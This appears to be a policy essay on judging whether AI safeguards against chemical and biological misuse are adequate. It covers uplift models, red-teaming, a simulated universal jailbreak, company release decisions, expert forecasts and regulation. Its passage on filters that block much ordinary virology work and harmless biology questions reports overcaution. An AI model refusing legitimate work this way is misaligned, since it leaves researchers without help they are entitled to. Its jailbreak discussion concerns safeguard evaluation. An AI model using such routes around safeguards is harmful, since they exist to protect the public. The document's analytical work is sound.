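An uplift model then converts the red team's hours into risk. Suppose a novice sends Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days with an unguarded model. If safeguards add E(r) days, then

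p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

where p is the chance of success after a given time. In words, users of the guarded model reach the same point later. What matters is how many of them would still be working by then.

In this invented example, the safeguards double the time needed for any given number of requests. Of 1,000 novices, half give up after 30 days and half after 60. Without safeguards, a user has a 0.5% chance of success after 15 days.

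| | Without AI | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance for those who stop after 30 days | 0.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance for those who stop after 60 days | 1.5% | 6% | 2% |
| Expected successes among all 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 12.5 |

The guarded model adds 2.5 successes per 1,000 attempts, and the unguarded model adds 30. To get the yearly risk, the company multiplies the added chance per attempt by the number of attempts a year and the average harm from a success. With 20 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, the result is

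0.0025 × 20 × 10,000 = 500 expected deaths a year

A company with a threshold of 1,000 could release this model, and one with a threshold of 100 could not. But if there were really two attempts a year instead of 20, the result would be 50, and both companies could release it. Red-teaming can't provide the number of attempts or the harm from each success, so both come from expert judgement. An error in either changes the result in direct proportion.

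Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model and accept that some of its assumptions are false, including that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They argue that a company can choose each input so that any error overstates the risk, but these overestimates multiply. If five inputs are each twice as high as they should be, the final estimate is 32 times what it should be. They acknowledge this danger of "crying wolf".

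### How quickly the company has to respond

Safeguards that hold at release may fail later, so the red team in the example keeps working while the product is on sale. If the team predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, the company has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues tested this deadline by simulating the release of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards stop working overnight. The risk did not jump at once because novices still needed time to finish their projects. With the example's settings, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, which left the company two months to spare.

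The simulation assumed that the jailbreak would not change how many people made an attempt. News of a working jailbreak could easily attract more people, and the risk would then rise sooner. The deadline also makes sense only for harms that take weeks or months to carry out. A pupil can make a fake image of a classmate in an evening, so a company that takes a month to respond is too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem.

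Their argument also depends on the claim that the model could push the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular path. The red team never tests this claim; in the example, expert assessment of the model's capabilities supports it. A model that mainly saved trained scientists time could pass every test of novices and still increase the danger.

### A real argument, with fewer numbers

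Anthropic had to make an argument of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Its standard was to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It decided against a numerical threshold, reasoning that there were no solid real-world statistics for calculating the risk.

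The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps that suit both approaches. The example safety case fits these principles, as might be expected, since three of the people who wrote it work at the institute.

| Step in the principles | Example by Clymer and colleagues | Anthropic's argument for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom | Keep expected harm from novices below a number | Put significant obstacles in the most likely paths |
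| List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others working | Refusals, filters, identity checks, bans, daily fixes | Refusals, filters, vetting of exempt users, a bug bounty, monitoring of black markets |
| Gather evidence, partly through outsiders | Red-team curves and a separate test of bans | A public challenge, a bug bounty, automated tests, the 24-person trial |
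| Plan regular reassessment | Continuous red-teaming, correction within a month | Review at least once a year, action within 30 days of a significant change |
| Decide whether all this is enough | Compare the estimated risk with the threshold | Judge each way of getting round the safeguards |

The principles specify what a company should document but not how much risk is acceptable. A company could complete all five steps carefully and still set itself an easy requirement. The institute recommends sharing the final justification with outside reviewers, who could object to an easy requirement as well as to weak evidence.

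Anthropic considered seven ways an attacker might get sustained help, including stealing the model and buying a private jailbreak. It was most concerned about a universal jailbreak that anyone could find with an internet search. It expected an effective one to be available on at most 10–20% of days.

That estimate still leaves between six and 12 days in a 60-day project on which a working jailbreak is public. A novice who needed advice at every stage would often be stuck, but one who saved up questions might get most of the answers on those days. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out later without AI, although it thought this less likely. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how novices use the model, which a trial could test by giving one group access every day and another access on one random day a week.

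Anthropic had better evidence that it could repair its filters. It trained a filter on variations of attacks from the first half of its red-teaming records and tested it on the second half. The share of attacks that worked fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. Both halves came from the same exercise, so a new kind of attack might be harder to stop.

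### What forecasters add

Experiments don't measure how many people will attempt mass harm or how often an attempt will become a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, first unconditionally and then under various assumptions about AI. The table gives the experts' median answers.

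| Assumption | Chance in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the last two rows, the protective measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or almost nine tenths. That is the estimated combined effect of AI companies defending against jailbreaks and keeping their leading models closed, and suppliers of synthetic DNA screening customers and orders. This estimate doesn't show what a chatbot's filters would achieve alone, particularly now that capable open-weight models exist.

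The two middle rows are also hard to reconcile. If half of all non-experts could actually make influenza, that should be more alarming than a high score on a written test, yet the experts gave it a slightly lower risk. The difference is probably noise, so small differences between such figures should not be given much weight.

Most of the experts underestimated AI progress. They thought AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Williams, Righetti and colleagues published the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, in July 2025.

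Taken literally, the table would then imply a risk of about 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel later in 2025, the median estimate for a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3%. The new panel may not have known about o3's result, or may have doubted that a test score matters so much. The 1.5% was an answer to a hypothetical question, so it would be wrong to quote it as an estimate of the current risk.

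Parry's panel made the opposite error about people, expecting AI to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. The two errors could both come from assuming that models which do well on tests are about equally useful in practice. If test scores then rise quickly and novices' success does not, forecasters who assume this would underestimate the scores and overestimate the novices' success.

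Sixty-five forecasters answered again after learning the results of the laboratory trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 kept it, and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, they put the risk at 0.7%. They evidently thought a large uplift for novices would matter, but a fivefold rise in laboratory success would not mean five times as many disasters. That is sensible, because the definition included accidents and novices would still have to get materials and carry out an attack.

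The forecasters disagreed widely. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. A year without an epidemic would not settle the disagreement, because that is the most likely outcome under all of these estimates. Forecasts can fill gaps in a calculation like the one by Clymer and colleagues, but a company should run the calculation at both ends of such a range. If the decision changes between 0.005% and 1%, the median forecast is not enough to justify it.

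### Decisions made under doubt

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model was capable enough to need the stricter protections. Its policy required them unless Anthropic could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. It had shown this for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. For Opus 4, it added the protections first and continued testing, and said it might remove them if the model proved less capable than feared.

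Anthropic designed the protections to target long sequences of help with weapons, not to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts or using jailbreaks that work for only a few requests. A journalist who got one such fact out of Opus 4 would therefore not have shown that the protections had failed.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company said it would treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards included refusals and a system that flagged suspicious requests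 for expert review.

Some of the test results behind the rating were suggestive but limited. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, Agent got four of ten questions right on one difficult biology test, compared with 1.5 for o3. Ten questions can't show much, and the model answered them without a novice involved. OpenAI used nearly the same wording when it gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 a High rating, which it reportedly lowered that autumn.

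By 2026, Anthropic was drawing finer distinctions. In June it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but was less sure how much the model might speed up experts. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. Treating the model this way was a choice about the level of protection, and didn't require proof that people with basic training had succeeded with the model's help.

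A company can also make different decisions for different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 does not have all of them. The accessibility of the model's most dangerous help then depends largely on who can get a Mythos account and how well those users protect their access keys.

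### What the EU and NIST ask for

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define measurable risk tiers in advance and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards, and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The code covers the risk of chemical and biological attacks, and it counts lowering the barriers for attackers as part of that risk.

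The safety margin puts some of the burden of proof on the company, because weak evidence requires a wider margin. But companies still define their own tiers, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally accessible models and both comply.

The US standards agency NIST's voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (second public draft, January 2025), recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, and manage it before release. It has separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on hacking, which is useful because the evidence on the two differs so much.

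### Who should have to prove what

The argument for acting when a company can't rule out a danger is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let q be the chance that a model would lead to a disaster if it had no extra safeguards, L the loss from that disaster, s the share of the risk that safeguards remove, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

q × s × L > C

Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion, and the safeguards cost $50 million and halve the risk. The safeguards are then worthwhile if q is above 0.1%. No trial with a few dozen participants could show that q is lower than that, so a company that waited for proof of danger would leave out safeguards that were worth their cost.

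*Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for taking this kind of precaution with ChatGPT agent and called the decision a model for other developers.

Critics can use the same formula. "Cannot be ruled out" doesn't give a value for q, and if q were one in a million, the safeguards in this example would cost 1,000 times what they saved. Because some doubt always remains, a rule that requires safeguards whenever there is doubt could require them forever. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research available at the time, judged existing studies immature and often speculative. That criticism applies less now that large experiments with novices have appeared, but the laboratory trial didn't find the large effect many people feared.

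Safeguards can also block legitimate work, which is easy to overlook. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic checked whether its filters covered a broad range of harmful biology. They blocked 72.3% of the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic treated as a sign of good coverage. But that test is mostly about standard methods that virologists use in beneficial work, so the figure also suggests that many virologists would have found the model useless for their ordinary questions. Anthropic lets vetted users apply for an exemption, but this helps researchers at established institutions more than a student working alone. In the repair experiment, the improved filter also blocked more harmless questions in one advanced biology set, 21.5% instead of 17.9%.

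The precautionary rule gives companies better incentives. A company that must keep its safeguards until it shows that a model is safe has a reason to pay for a trial large enough to be convincing. If it needs safeguards only after somebody proves that the model is dangerous, it does better by running a small trial or none. The company is also best able to produce the evidence, because it controls the model and most of the data.

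How much evidence of danger a company should need before acting depends on the action. A filter is fairly cheap and easy to loosen, so a plausible threat model and worrying test scores seem enough to justify adding one. Cancelling a release costs much more and deserves stronger evidence. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once they release it, so they should first have to show that the danger is small, or that people can already get the same help from other open models.

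A company that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger should also publish the result that would lead it to relax them, such as a trial that rules out an increase of more than three percentage points in novices' success rate. Otherwise, if it later relaxes the safeguards, outsiders can't tell whether it did so because of new evidence or commercial pressure.
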